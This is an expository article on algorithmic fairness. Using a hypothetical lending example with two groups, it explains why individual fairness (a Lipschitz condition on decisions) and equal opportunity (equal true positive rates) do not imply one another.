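# Individual fairness and equal opportunity: why neither guarantees the other

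## Scores, groups and error rates: the background

Individual fairness and equal opportunity are two criteria for judging whether an automated decision, such as the approval of a loan, discriminates. Individual fairness, which dates from 2011, requires that any two applicants who are alike in the respects that matter for a loan have nearly the same chance of getting one. Equal opportunity, which dates from 2016, requires that among applicants who would repay a loan, the same share get one whatever their race or sex. A lender can meet one criterion without meeting the other, even though the two sound similar.

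Individual fairness and equal opportunity both belong to the study of algorithmic fairness, which draws on computer science, law and philosophy. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats the divide between individual and group measures as a central organising distinction of the literature, and *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) reviews the conflicts between the two kinds. Researchers have proposed dozens of measures over the past decade without agreeing on which is right, as de Raaij (2026) notes in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes from Harvard.

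### From features to a decision

A classifier is a rule that guesses an unknown fact about a person from facts already on record. For example, a lender might use an applicant's income, credit history and existing debts to predict whether the applicant will repay. The known facts are the features, written X. The unknown fact is the label, written Y, with Y = 1 for an applicant who repays and Y = 0 for one who defaults. A learning program builds the classifier by finding patterns that connect features to labels in the records of past borrowers, whose labels the lender already knows.

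Most classifiers first compute a score and then turn it into a decision. The textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) describes the ideal score as a conditional probability, r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). In lending, this is the share of people with features x who repay. Real scores only approximate it, because no dataset has enough people with every possible combination of features. To turn the score into a decision, the lender sets a threshold t, approves everyone whose score is above it and rejects the rest.

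The most profitable cut-off depends on the lender's gain g from a repaid loan and its loss l from a default. Lending to a person with score r earns r·g − (1 − r)·l on average, which is positive exactly when r is greater than l/(g + l). If a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns, the cut-off is 0.5. Usually a default costs far more, so the cut-off is higher. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) uses data on FICO scores, which US lenders use widely and which run from 300 to 850. A common cut-off for prime-rate loans is 620, which in that data corresponds to an 82% chance of not defaulting. A lender that breaks even at that score loses about four and a half times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

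The label needs as much care as the score. In those data, a person counted as in default after failing to pay a debt on any account for at least 90 days within a period of 18 to 24 months. That is a much broader event than failing to repay one new loan, which Hardt and colleagues put at only about a 2% chance at the same cut-off. Any fairness test that refers to "people who would repay" therefore depends on how the record-keeper defined repayment. Some authors write Y = 1 for the bad outcome, such as default or a new crime, so "positive" refers to the unfavourable result. Here Y = 1 is always the favourable outcome.

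### Groups, and an example with two of them

A protected attribute, written A, is a characteristic such as race or sex that divides people into groups and has been a basis for unjustified bad treatment in the past. In American lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 sets the list by forbidding creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. The extent of this protection is still disputed. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the plaintiffs' side, reports a suit of 29 October 2026 against the federal consumer finance regulator for cutting back the rules that implement the Act.

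Deleting A from the records is rarely enough for a lender to comply, because other features reveal it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of browsing history. A visit to one website is only faintly correlated with being a woman, but hundreds of such signals together predict sex rather well, and a classifier will reconstruct sex from them if it is useful for prediction. This is called redundant encoding, and it is one reason why most work on fairness uses A to compare what happens to each group.

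A hypothetical lender has 440 applicants from two groups, S and T, and uses a score with only three possible values.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| S | 0.3 | 210 | 63 | 147 |
| **S, total** | | **280** | **126** | **154** |
| T | 0.9 | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| T | 0.7 | 90 | 63 | 27 |
| **T, total** | | **160** | **126** | **34** |

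In each group, 126 people would repay, and 63 of them have the top score of 0.9. The other 63 score 0.7 in T, as do 27 people who would default. In S, the other 63 score 0.3, as do 147 people who would default. The share of a group with Y = 1 is its base rate, which is 45% in S and about 79% in T.

The table lists the label of every applicant, including those a lender would turn down. No real lender has all these labels, because it learns who repays only from the loans it makes. Using an invented population avoids this problem and keeps the focus on the criteria themselves.

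### Two ways of being wrong

A lender can make two kinds of mistake. It can refuse someone who would have repaid, or lend to someone who defaults. Two rates track these mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay (Y = 1) whom the lender approves. The false positive rate is the share of people who would default (Y = 0) whom it approves. Mixing up the denominators causes much confusion. The false positive rate divides by everyone who would default, not by everyone who got a loan.

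Suppose the lender now sets a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone. In S it approves the 70 people who score 0.9 and refuses the other 210. Of the 126 people in S who would repay, 63 get a loan, so the true positive rate is 50%. In T every applicant scores above 0.5, so all 126 who would repay get a loan and the true positive rate is 100%. The false positive rates differ even more, at 7 of 154 (under 5%) in S and 34 of 34 (100%) in T.

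So a person in S who would repay has a 50% chance of getting a loan, while a person in T who would repay is certain to get one. The lender applied the same rule to both and never looked at group membership. The gap comes from the score, which places half of S's good borrowers in a large pool of people who mostly default, and the lender cannot identify the good borrowers within it. The exact figures depend on the cut-off.

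The numbers were chosen to produce the gap, but gaps of this kind appear under much milder assumptions. De Raaij takes one group whose chances of repaying are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and another whose chances are spread evenly between one half and 1, and approves everyone at 75% or above. The true positive rates are about 44% and 58% respectively. Such gaps appear in real data as well. Hardt and colleagues applied the cut-off of 620 to their sample of about 300,000 credit scores from 2003. Among people who did not default, Black people were much less likely to clear it than white or Asian people.

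### A score can be accurate and still give unequal error rates

A natural reaction is to blame the score and call it biased against S. In one important sense it is not. A score is calibrated if its values match what happens: among all people with score r, a share r turn out to have Y = 1. It is calibrated by group if this holds inside each group separately, or in symbols

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

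for every score r and every group a that contains people with that score. The example passes exactly. Of the people scoring 0.9, 63 in 70 repay, in S and in T alike. The repayment rate is 63 in 210 at a score of 0.3 and 63 in 90 at a score of 0.7. A score of 0.9 is therefore the same evidence about a member of S as about a member of T.

Not all authors use "calibration" in the same way. *Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) uses it for a weaker condition, that people with equal scores repay at equal rates in both groups, whatever that rate is. The difference is small, since relabelling the scores turns the weaker condition into the stronger one.

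Calibration describes sets of people who share a score. Barocas and colleagues warn against reading the score as an individual's probability. In the example, 63 of the 210 people in S who score 0.3 will repay, yet all 63 have the same low score as the 147 who will not.

Calibration by group is also fairly easy to achieve. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model to predict income from US census survey data for California, Texas and Florida, with no fairness constraint, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. This generally requires the model's inputs to identify a person's group, directly or through other features. Where they do, the calibrated score a lender advertises is often the result of ordinary good practice.

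In 2016, a public controversy arose over COMPAS, a program that many American courts consult on how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* credits the dispute with starting much of the present literature. The program's defenders based their case on its calibration, since Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica pointed to its unequal error rates. Among defendants who had not reoffended, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

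Both sides had their facts right. Computer scientists soon proved that, outside special cases, a score cannot have both equal meaning and equal error rates across groups when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The theorem deals with both error rates at once, whereas equal opportunity concerns only the true positive rate. Nor does the theorem address whether similar individuals get similar treatment. It therefore does not settle the subject, although it is often cited as if it did.

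### Statistical parity and the two proposals that followed it

The simplest group criterion ignores both scores and labels. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, asks that the lender approve the same share of every group:

P(approved | S) = P(approved | T).

With the cut-off at 0.5, the lender approves 70 of 280 applicants in S (25%) and all 160 in T, so it is far from parity. In practice, people often accept a gap in approval rates below a small number ε. Psychologists studying educational tests in the 1960s and 1970s wrote down several group criteria, including parity, and noticed that they conflict.

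Statistical parity is easy to state and check, and for some purposes it may be what people want. But Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) argue in *Fairness Through Awareness* that a lender can satisfy it and still treat individuals in a blatantly unfair way. They proposed replacing comparisons of group averages with individual fairness, which requires that the lender's treatment of two people differ by no more than a similarity metric allows. The metric is a function d(x, y) that measures how different two people are for the task at hand.

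Five years later Moritz Hardt, who had co-written that proposal, returned to the problem with Eric Price and Nathan Srebro. They accepted the earlier criticism of statistical parity but observed that a suitable metric can be hard to come up with. They kept the comparison between groups but restricted it to people who would repay. The resulting criterion, equal opportunity, requires equal true positive rates across groups. Both criteria thus began as responses to the same criticism of statistical parity. Checking individual fairness requires the metric but not the labels, and the reverse is true of equal opportunity.

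Checking the lender in the example against both criteria requires a metric on the population, and the simplest is the difference between two people's scores. An applicant from S and an applicant from T who both score 0.9 are at distance 0 and count as alike. Applicants with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 are 0.2 apart, those with 0.7 and 0.3 are 0.4 apart, and those with 0.9 and 0.3 are 0.6 apart. Dwork and colleagues mention credit scores as a metric already in use, though they add that such a score looks more like a measure of quality than of similarity. Other metrics are possible, and the choice is debatable. This one uses a score that is correct for both groups, so if the lender meets only one of the two criteria, an inaccurate score is not the cause.

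Suppose a lender satisfies equal opportunity, so that people who would repay are as likely to get a loan in S as in T. Does this guarantee individual fairness, so that any two similar applicants have similar chances of getting a loan? Conversely, does individual fairness guarantee equal opportunity?

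## Individual fairness as a Lipschitz condition

Individual fairness limits the gap between two people's chances, and the limit is tighter the more alike they are. Let M be a randomised classifier, a rule that gives each person a probability of each possible decision instead of a fixed yes or no. For a lender, M(x) might be a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of refusal for applicant x. Dwork and colleagues call M individually fair if

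D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of people x and y.

On the right, d is the similarity metric, which comes from outside the lender, ideally from a regulator. Distances must never be negative and must be the same in both directions, and everyone must be at distance 0 from themselves. Two different people may also be at distance 0, like applicants with equal scores in the running example. As Räz (2022) points out in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, this makes d strictly a pseudo-metric.

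D, on the left, measures how different the chances of x and y are. Mathematicians call an inequality of this form a Lipschitz condition, which means that the output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, still treat it as the canonical form of individual fairness and write the multiple as a constant c in front of d. Dwork and colleagues set c to 1, which loses no generality because rescaling d has the same effect as changing c.

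The inequality includes neither the label nor the protected attribute. It applies equally to pairs of applicants from the same group and pairs from different groups, and race or sex matters only if the metric depends on it.

### Two measures of a difference in chances

Dwork and colleagues give two candidates for D. Total variation distance adds up the differences in the probability of each outcome o and halves the sum:

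D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(o) − Q(o)|.

With only two outcomes, approval and refusal, this is simply the gap between the two approval probabilities. The relative distance uses ratios instead:

D_∞(P, Q) = the largest value of |ln(P(o)/Q(o))| over all outcomes o.

If two applicants are at distance 0.1, total variation allows their approval chances to differ by up to ten percentage points. Under the relative distance, neither approval nor refusal may be more than e^0.1 (about 1.105) times as likely for one applicant as for the other.

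| Chance of approval for x | Allowed for y at distance 0.1, total variation | Allowed for y at distance 0.1, relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% to 60% | 45.2% to 54.8% |
| 90% | 80% to 100% | 88.9% to 91.0% |
| 2% | 0% to 12% | 1.8% to 2.2% |
| 0% | 0% to 10% | 0% only |

The choice between total variation and the relative distance matters most when one outcome is rare. Total variation allows two people at distance 0.1 to have 2% and 12% chances of getting the loan, although the second person is six times as likely to get it. The relative distance is always at least as strict, so a rule that passes under it also passes under total variation with the same metric.

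Dwork and colleagues suggest that the relative distance may be the better choice because of its scale. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the metric must set the distance between very dissimilar people close to 1 before a lender is free to treat them differently. The relative distance has no upper limit, but under it, if a lender gives one applicant no chance of a loan, everyone at a finite distance from that applicant must also have no chance. The calculations below use total variation, which is simpler and is the measure for which the theorem linking individual fairness to statistical parity is exact.

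Both measures compare the chances of identical outcomes and ignore how close two different outcomes are, which gives odd results when the outcome is a number. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, imagine that Charlie always receives a score of 0.7, while Danielle receives slightly more or slightly less than 0.7, depending on a coin toss. The total variation distance between them is 1, the maximum, although they are treated nearly the same. For scores, researchers such as Räz instead use the difference between the numbers. "Individually fair" can therefore describe a score or a decision, and the two are easy to confuse. A score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a loan only if the lender holds a lottery with those odds.

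With the relative distance, individual fairness generalises differential privacy, which guarantees that adding or removing one record hardly changes the published answer to a question about a database. If databases take the place of people, and d is ε times the number of records by which two databases differ, the Lipschitz condition is the definition of ε-differential privacy.

### The lender's best fair rule

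Many rules can satisfy the condition for the same metric. If the metric is based on creditworthiness, an advertiser seeking people with good credit and one seeking people with poor credit can both comply. Dwork and colleagues leave the choice of rule to the decision-maker, who assigns a loss to each outcome for each person and chooses the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition.

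This search is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear in the unknowns, which here are the probabilities. Each pair of people adds one constraint. With two outcomes, that constraint is |p₁ − p₂| ≤ d, which splits into the linear inequalities p₁ − p₂ ≤ d and p₂ − p₁ ≤ d. The 440 applicants in the running example form 96,580 pairs, which a computer can handle easily.

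Three applicants are few enough to solve by hand. Suppose they score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and the lender earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 150 on a default. The most profitable cut-off is then 0.6, which separates these scores just as 0.5 did. The lender expects to earn 75 from the first applicant (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150) and 25 from the second, and to lose 75 on the third. Minimising its loss means maximising

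75p₁ + 25p₂ − 75p₃,

where the approval chances p₁ and p₂ may differ by at most 0.2, p₂ and p₃ by at most 0.4, and p₁ and p₃ by at most 0.6.

Without these constraints, the lender would approve the first two applicants, refuse the third and expect to earn 100. With them, if p₁ is 1, p₂ must be at least 0.8 and p₃ at least 0.4. Those minimum values earn 75 + 20 − 30 = 65. Raising p₂ further would earn 25 per unit, but p₃ would have to rise equally, losing 75 per unit. Lowering all three chances together would lose 100 per unit on the first two applicants and save only 75 on the third. In a linear program, a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall, so the lender should give the applicants approval chances of 100%, 80% and 40%, and it expects to earn 35 less than it would without the constraints.

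The best fair rule depends on the mix of applicants. The full example has 140 people at 0.9, 90 at 0.7 and 210 at 0.3. With so many low scores, lowering everyone's chances together saves the lender more than it loses, until the applicants at 0.3 have no chance. The best fair rule gives the three groups chances of 60%, 40% and 0%. Under the same metric, an applicant who scores 0.9 is certain of a loan when there are three applicants but has only a 60% chance when there are 440. The metric limits only the gaps between people's chances, and the lender's costs and the rest of the applicants determine how high those chances are.

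### What the condition forbids and what it permits

People at distance 0 must have identical chances of getting a loan. A lender therefore cannot give applicants from S who score 0.9 a worse chance than applicants from T with the same score, whatever its motive. Among the people in S who score 0.3, the 63 who would repay must also have the same chance as the 147 who would default.

A constant classifier, which gives everyone the same chances, always satisfies the condition because D is 0 for every pair. Refusing everyone is individually fair in this sense, as is approving everyone or giving everyone a 10% chance of approval. The linear program therefore always has a solution, but a useful rule must also distinguish good borrowers from bad ones.

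The condition also limits the size of a difference in treatment but not its direction. Suppose the lender approves each applicant with a probability of 1.2 minus the score. The approval probability is then 30% at a score of 0.9, 50% at 0.7 and 90% at 0.3. The difference in probability between any two applicants equals the difference between their scores, so the rule satisfies the condition, although it favours the applicants most likely to default.

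Räz generalises the point for scores: any change that never moves two scores further apart keeps an individually fair score individually fair. One such change reverses the order of scores within a chosen interval. If one group's members cluster in that interval, the reversal ranks the group's weaker candidates above its stronger ones. Dwork and colleagues had used a similar abuse to argue against statistical parity. A lender that cares only about profit has no reason to do this, but one that wants to harm a group might, provided that the group's scores are concentrated in a suitable interval and the lender does not mind harming others.

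Later processing preserves the condition if it uses only the classifier's output. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertising network that sorted web users into 66 market segments, from which a bank chose the credit card to show each visitor. If the network assigns segments by a lottery that meets the condition, and the bank sees only the segment drawn, then the bank's choice of card also meets it, whatever rule the bank uses. Because the bank treats everyone in a segment alike, its rule can reduce the differences between people's chances but cannot increase them.

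This guarantee fails if the second stage uses anything more. For example, if an employer picks a team by a fair lottery and then promotes its best performer, a person's chance of promotion depends on who else was picked. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan show that two such stages, each fair on its own terms, can combine into a process that treats similar people arbitrarily differently.

### Why a sharp cut-off fails

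A cut-off is another second stage that uses more than the drawn outcome, because it acts on the score itself. Under a fixed cut-off, every applicant's chance is either 0 or 1. The chances of two people on opposite sides therefore differ by 1, which the condition allows only if the distance between them is at least 1.

In the running example, a cut-off of 0.8 makes the chances of approval for applicants with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 differ by 1, although the condition allows a gap of only 0.2. The earlier cut-off of 0.5 gives these two applicants the same chance, but it makes the chances for applicants with scores of 0.7 and 0.3 differ by 1, where the allowed gap is 0.4. The lender in the first section therefore fails individual fairness, even though its score is accurate for both groups and is equal for people at distance 0.

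Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) describe this threshold effect in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*. Under a rule they examine for white loan applicants, someone with a credit score of 25 has a 50% chance of a loan, while someone with a score of 24.5 has none, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default. A larger constant does not solve the problem when scores vary continuously, because some pair of people on either side of the threshold will always be close enough together to violate the condition. Zuo and Khalili (2026) prove in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* that a fixed threshold violates the condition for any constant in a setting where applicants can improve their features at a cost.

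Randomising decisions lets a lender meet the Lipschitz condition while giving applicants different chances of approval. No two applicants in the running example are as much as 1 apart, so the only fixed rules that meet the condition are to approve everyone and to refuse everyone. For the three applicants, approving everyone earns 25 and refusing everyone earns nothing, while the best lottery that meets the condition earns 65. Fixed rules are limited to the same two options in any population where a chain of steps shorter than 1 connects each person to every other, because a fixed rule must give the same decision at both ends of each step.

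The lender can randomise by drawing the cut-off itself. If it draws a number uniformly at random between −0.1 and 0.9 and approves everyone who scores at least that much, the chances of approval are exactly the 100%, 80% and 40% found above. Zuo and Khalili show that a random threshold satisfies the condition whenever no single value or narrow band of values is too likely. They too use a linear program to find the most accurate distribution that qualifies.

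### The objection to lotteries

Because the condition governs only the odds, two applicants with equal chances may still receive different decisions, and the one who loses the draw may find little comfort in having had the same odds as the winner. In the usual terms, individual fairness is an ex-ante criterion. Ex-ante fairness concerns expected results, while ex-post fairness must hold in every outcome of the lottery (*Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, 2026).

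If the lender runs a separate lottery for each applicant, two people who both have an 80% chance of approval get different decisions 32% of the time, whereas if it draws one threshold for everyone, they always get the same decision. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) proves that with a single random threshold, the actual decisions also satisfy the Lipschitz condition on average over the draws: two people receive different decisions no more often than the metric allows. A method that in effect gives each person a separate threshold can be almost as unfair as tossing a coin for each person.

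The single draw makes the total number of loans unpredictable. With the cut-off drawn as above, the lender approves 140, 230 or all 440 applicants, whereas separate draws would keep the total near the average of 296. A shared draw also doesn't remove the objection entirely. Two people with scores of 0.70 and 0.69 can still fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, and two with the same score can face different cut-offs if they apply on different days. Wu and colleagues also prove that some unfairness remains whenever the lender draws from a finite list of fixed rules and people vary continuously. With 100 possible cut-offs, the chances of approval for some pair of very similar people must differ by at least about one percentage point more than the metric allows.

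*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) defends unequal draws on moral grounds, using the philosopher John Broome's account of fairness. In that account, people's claims to a good can vary in strength. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving each an equal chance respects both claims as far as possible. Broome adds that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker should still have some chance, so he favours a lottery weighted by the strength of claims.

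Broome's argument supports the Lipschitz condition only in part. He requires that people with stronger claims get better chances, which the Lipschitz condition does not, and he sets no limit on how quickly chances fall as claims weaken. His argument also assumes a scarce good to which people have claims. It therefore fits allocating kidneys better than making loans, since a lender with enough capital can fund every applicant it expects to repay.

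Jain and colleagues' second argument does apply to lending. Predictions are uncertain, and a fixed rule makes its mistakes on the same people every time. If many firms use similar models, every firm may reject those people, whereas a lottery gives them a chance at each one.

Critics of randomised decisions object that they waste information the decision-maker already has and that some people lose out only through bad luck. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) collects such objections to lotteries that equalise error rates between groups. The objection about waste applies here too, as the lender's loss of 35 shows. The objection about luck is weaker against a lottery whose odds follow the score, because applicants with stronger records still have better odds. Repeat applications are a practical problem. If the lender makes a new draw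 each time, someone with a 40% chance who applies five times has a 92% chance of at least one approval.

### Tolerating a small share of violations

The linear program covers a fixed list of people, but a lender that learns from past borrowers also needs to be fair to future applicants. Rothblum and Yona (2018) show in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* that the exact condition does not reliably carry over to new people. A rule can satisfy it for every pair in the training data and still mistreat a small set of people missing from that data.

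Requiring the exact condition to hold for everyone can make learning impossible in practice. Rothblum and Yona construct a metric in which each person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 with the opposite label. No efficient program can tell this metric from a second one that places everyone at distance 1 from everyone else and so imposes no constraint. Under the second metric, a simple rule predicts every label correctly. But an efficient learner that must never break the condition cannot rule out the hidden counterparts, so it can do little better than guess. The proof relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, and its metrics are artificial.

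Their remedy, approximate metric-fairness, allows violations on a small share of pairs. Write p(x) for the approval chance of x. A rule is (α, γ)-approximately metric-fair if, for two people x and y drawn at random from the population,

P(|p(x) − p(y)| > d(x, y) + γ) ≤ α.

The rule may treat two people differently by a small amount γ more than the original condition allows, and α is the share of pairs that may exceed even this looser limit. Setting both to 0 restores the original condition, except for pairs that never arise in a random draw. With enough training data, a rule that meets the relaxed condition on the sample very probably meets it on the whole population, with slightly larger α and γ. The hidden counterparts no longer matter, because two people drawn at random are almost never counterparts. Rothblum and Yona also give efficient learning methods for linear and logistic regression.

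The relaxation gives up the guarantee to each individual. With α = 1%, a lender could pick two of the 440 applicants with scores of 0.9, refuse both outright, treat everyone else fairly and still satisfy the rule, because only about 0.9% of random pairs include either of the two. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that single people and small groups lose their protection. Any group whose share of the population is well above α keeps its protection on average, and nobody has to name the group in advance. The fixed cut-off of 0.5 still fails the relaxed rule, since about half of all random pairs lie on opposite sides of it.

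Zhao and Ng propose a different relaxation, which checks people one at a time. It compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people and flags large deviations. It would flag the two refused applicants, because their chance of a loan is 0 and their neighbours' chance is much higher. But differences from individual neighbours can cancel out in the average. An applicant with a 50% chance has a deviation of 0 even if half of the equally close neighbours are certain to get a loan and the other half are certain to be refused.

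## Equal opportunity and why it does not imply individual fairness

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates in the two groups. If Ŷ = 1 stands for an approval and Ŷ = 0 for a refusal, the condition is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = S) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = T).

Hardt and colleagues derive this condition by relaxing a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which adds the same requirement for people who would default:

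P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = S) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = T) for y = 1 and y = 0.

Under equalized odds, the lender's decision is independent of the applicant's group, given whether the applicant would repay. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* uses the common name "separation" for this property.

In the running example, a cut-off of 0.5 fails equal opportunity, but a cut-off of 0.8 satisfies it. At 0.8, the lender approves only applicants who score 0.9, including 63 of the 126 good borrowers in each group. The higher cut-off still fails equalized odds, because the false positive rate is 7 in 154 (about 5%) in S and 7 in 34 (about 21%) in T.

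### Why Hardt, Price and Srebro chose it

Suppose a lender could foresee exactly who will repay and approved only those people. It would approve 45% of S and 79% of T, which violates statistical parity. Hardt and colleagues consider this a flaw in parity, since decisions that match actual outcomes can hardly be called discriminatory. A perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group. Better prediction makes both criteria easier to meet, so a lender that wants to comply has a reason to predict well for everyone.

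Their other argument is that equal opportunity shifts the burden of poor prediction from borrowers to the lender. A lender that only maximises profit may decide that a small group is not worth the effort of understanding, and good borrowers in that group then go without loans. Under equal opportunity, the lender must give them the same chance of a loan as good borrowers in other groups, and it loses money until it learns to recognise them.

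The running example shows the size of this incentive. Assume again that the lender earns 100 on a repaid loan and loses 150 on a default. With the cut-off of 0.5, it expects to earn 12,750. Under equal opportunity, it can earn at most 10,500 with the same score, by approving only the applicants at 0.9. Suppose better data would let it pick out the 63 good borrowers among S's low scorers. It could then approve them and everyone in T, and earn 19,050. The better data is worth 8,550 to a lender that must satisfy equal opportunity, compared with 6,300 to one that need not.

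But applicants in T also bear some of the burden. Until the lender has the better data, it complies by refusing the 90 applicants in T who score 0.7, 63 of whom would have repaid, and nobody in S gains a loan.

### Oblivious criteria

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of the label, the group and the prediction (or score). With two groups, two labels and two decisions, this distribution is given by eight numbers, which count the people the lender approves and refuses in each combination of group and label. Equal opportunity, statistical parity and calibration by group are all oblivious. Individual fairness is not oblivious because it depends on the distance between individual applicants, which can't be computed from the joint distribution.

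An oblivious criterion is practical because an outsider can check it using only the decisions, the groups and the eventual outcomes, even if a company keeps its features and formulas secret, as companies often do. Hardt and colleagues thought that going beyond oblivious criteria requires subjective interpretation of particular features or assumptions about what causes what, and they wanted to avoid both.

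They also used two imaginary situations to prove how much this leaves out. In one, the lender knows an applicant's financial activity and a marker of group membership, such as the language spoken at home. Repayment rates differ between the groups, so the most accurate score adds the two, raising or lowering people's scores according to their group. In the other, the chance of repaying depends only on wealth, which differs between the groups, and the most accurate score is wealth itself. Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that label, group and score have the same joint distribution in both situations. Any oblivious test must therefore give the same result for a score that profiles people by group and a score that measures only their wealth. Looking at the features as well does not help unless someone interprets them.

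For this reason, Hardt and colleagues offer the criterion as a way to find problems that need closer investigation. They do not treat passing it as conclusive proof of fairness, or failing it as proof of unfairness.

### Exchanging decisions inside a cell

Obliviousness also explains why equal opportunity cannot guarantee individual fairness. Divide the applicants into four cells by group and label. Suppose the lender approves two very similar applicants, x and y, and refuses a third, z, from the same cell as x. Now swap the decisions for x and z. The cell contains as many approvals and refusals as before, so none of the eight numbers changes, and the lender still passes every oblivious test it passed before. But it now refuses x and approves y, even though they are very similar. The same kind of swap can separate two similar applicants who were both refused. The argument works whenever the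 lender approves some people in x's cell and refuses others.

A lender could not plan such an exchange, because it does not know the labels when it decides. The argument still holds, since it concerns what a passing result proves. A lender can also produce the same effect without knowing any labels. Suppose it approves applicants born on odd-numbered days and refuses the rest. If birthdays are unrelated to group and to repayment, then in a large population about half the applicants in every cell will get loans. The lender satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and statistical parity, yet two applicants with identical finances, born a day apart, can get opposite decisions.

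The running example shows that equal opportunity does not imply individual fairness. The lender approves applicants in T who score 0.9 and refuses those who score 0.7, but does the reverse in S.

| Group | Score | Decision | Would repay (Y = 1) | Would default (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.9 | refuse | 63 | 7 |
| S | 0.3 | approve | 63 | 147 |
| T | 0.9 | approve | 63 | 7 |
| T | 0.7 | refuse | 63 | 27 |

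The true positive rate is 63 in 126, or 50%, in both groups, so the lender satisfies equal opportunity exactly. But the lender always refuses applicants from S who score 0.9 and always lends to applicants from T with the same score. This violates individual fairness for 4,900 pairs of applicants at distance 0.

Every sharp cut-off breaks the Lipschitz condition somewhere, so the failure that matters here is the one at distance 0, between applicants with the same score. A lottery would not remove it. If the lender approved applicants with probability 80% where the table has "approve" and 20% where it has "refuse", both true positive rates would still be 50%, and these applicants would still have approval chances 60 percentage points apart.

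The sensible cut-off of 0.8 and the rule in the table differ only in S, where the lender has swapped the decisions for 63 good borrowers with those for 63 other good borrowers. Both rules therefore have the same true positive rates. No profit-seeking lender would choose the rule in the table, because it turns an expected gain of 10,500 into a loss of the same size. The example proves that equal opportunity does not imply individual fairness, but not that real lenders behave this way. Lenders do have an ordinary motive for treating applicants with equal scores differently when they meet equal opportunity by setting a separate threshold for each group.

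There is less evidence from practice, but *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that deployed systems treat individuals inconsistently even when their aggregate fairness figures look acceptable.

### Defaulters and the perfect predictor

Equal opportunity does not constrain decisions about people who would default. In the table, the lender approves 147 of the 154 defaulters in S (95%) and 7 of the 34 in T (21%), and this gap does not violate the criterion. The lender could also approve one defaulter and refuse another with the same record without violating it.

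One defence of equal opportunity is that people who will not repay have no claim to a loan, so refusing them does them no wrong. Hardt and colleagues accept that equal opportunity can make loans easier to get for defaulters from minority groups than for other defaulters, but they think the incentives are still right because the lender can end the difference by predicting better. However, the lender learns the label, which records whether someone repaid, only after making the decision. Until then, it cannot distinguish the seven people in S who score 0.9 and will default from the 63 who will repay, and some of the seven may default because of an unforeseeable illness or job loss. Individual fairness protects them in the same way as the others because it does not use labels.

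Equalized odds does constrain the treatment of defaulters, but only on average, as the birthday rule shows. Even a lender that makes no mistakes can violate individual fairness. The perfect predictor gives everyone in a cell the same decision, so there are no decisions to exchange within a cell, but similar people in different cells can receive opposite decisions. Among the 210 applicants in S who score 0.3, it approves 63 and refuses 147, although all are at distance 0 from one another. Across the whole population, it gives opposite decisions to 12,726 pairs of applicants with equal scores.

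In general, the perfect predictor satisfies the Lipschitz condition only if everyone who would repay is at a distance of at least 1 from everyone who would default. Whether it is individually fair therefore depends on which differences the metric counts as relevant. A lender that predicts perfectly must have information that separates people with equal scores, and one could argue that a good metric would use that information too. This argument works if the information concerns something that ought to count, such as a hidden debt. It is much weaker if two people have the same income, debts and history, and differ only in that one person's employer will close next year.

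### Old objections to statistical parity

Dwork and colleagues raised three objections to statistical parity, which they called reduced utility, the self-fulfilling prophecy and subset targeting. Equal opportunity was meant to improve on parity, so it is worth testing whether the same objections apply to it.

Their case of reduced utility involves an employer that doesn't understand its applicants. In group S, the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while outside S it is the other way round. An employer that looks for talent among finance students will choose the wrong people from S, yet it can still hire equal shares of both groups. For example, say each group has 200 students, of whom 100 are talented and 100 study finance, but the finance students include only 20 of the talented in S and 80 of the talented elsewhere. An employer that hires every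 finance student takes half of each group, as parity requires, but its true positive rates are 20% and 80%, which violates equal opportunity. Calculating those rates requires labels for people the employer never hired, so if it judges talent only from its own staff, it will never learn about the talented engineers it missed.

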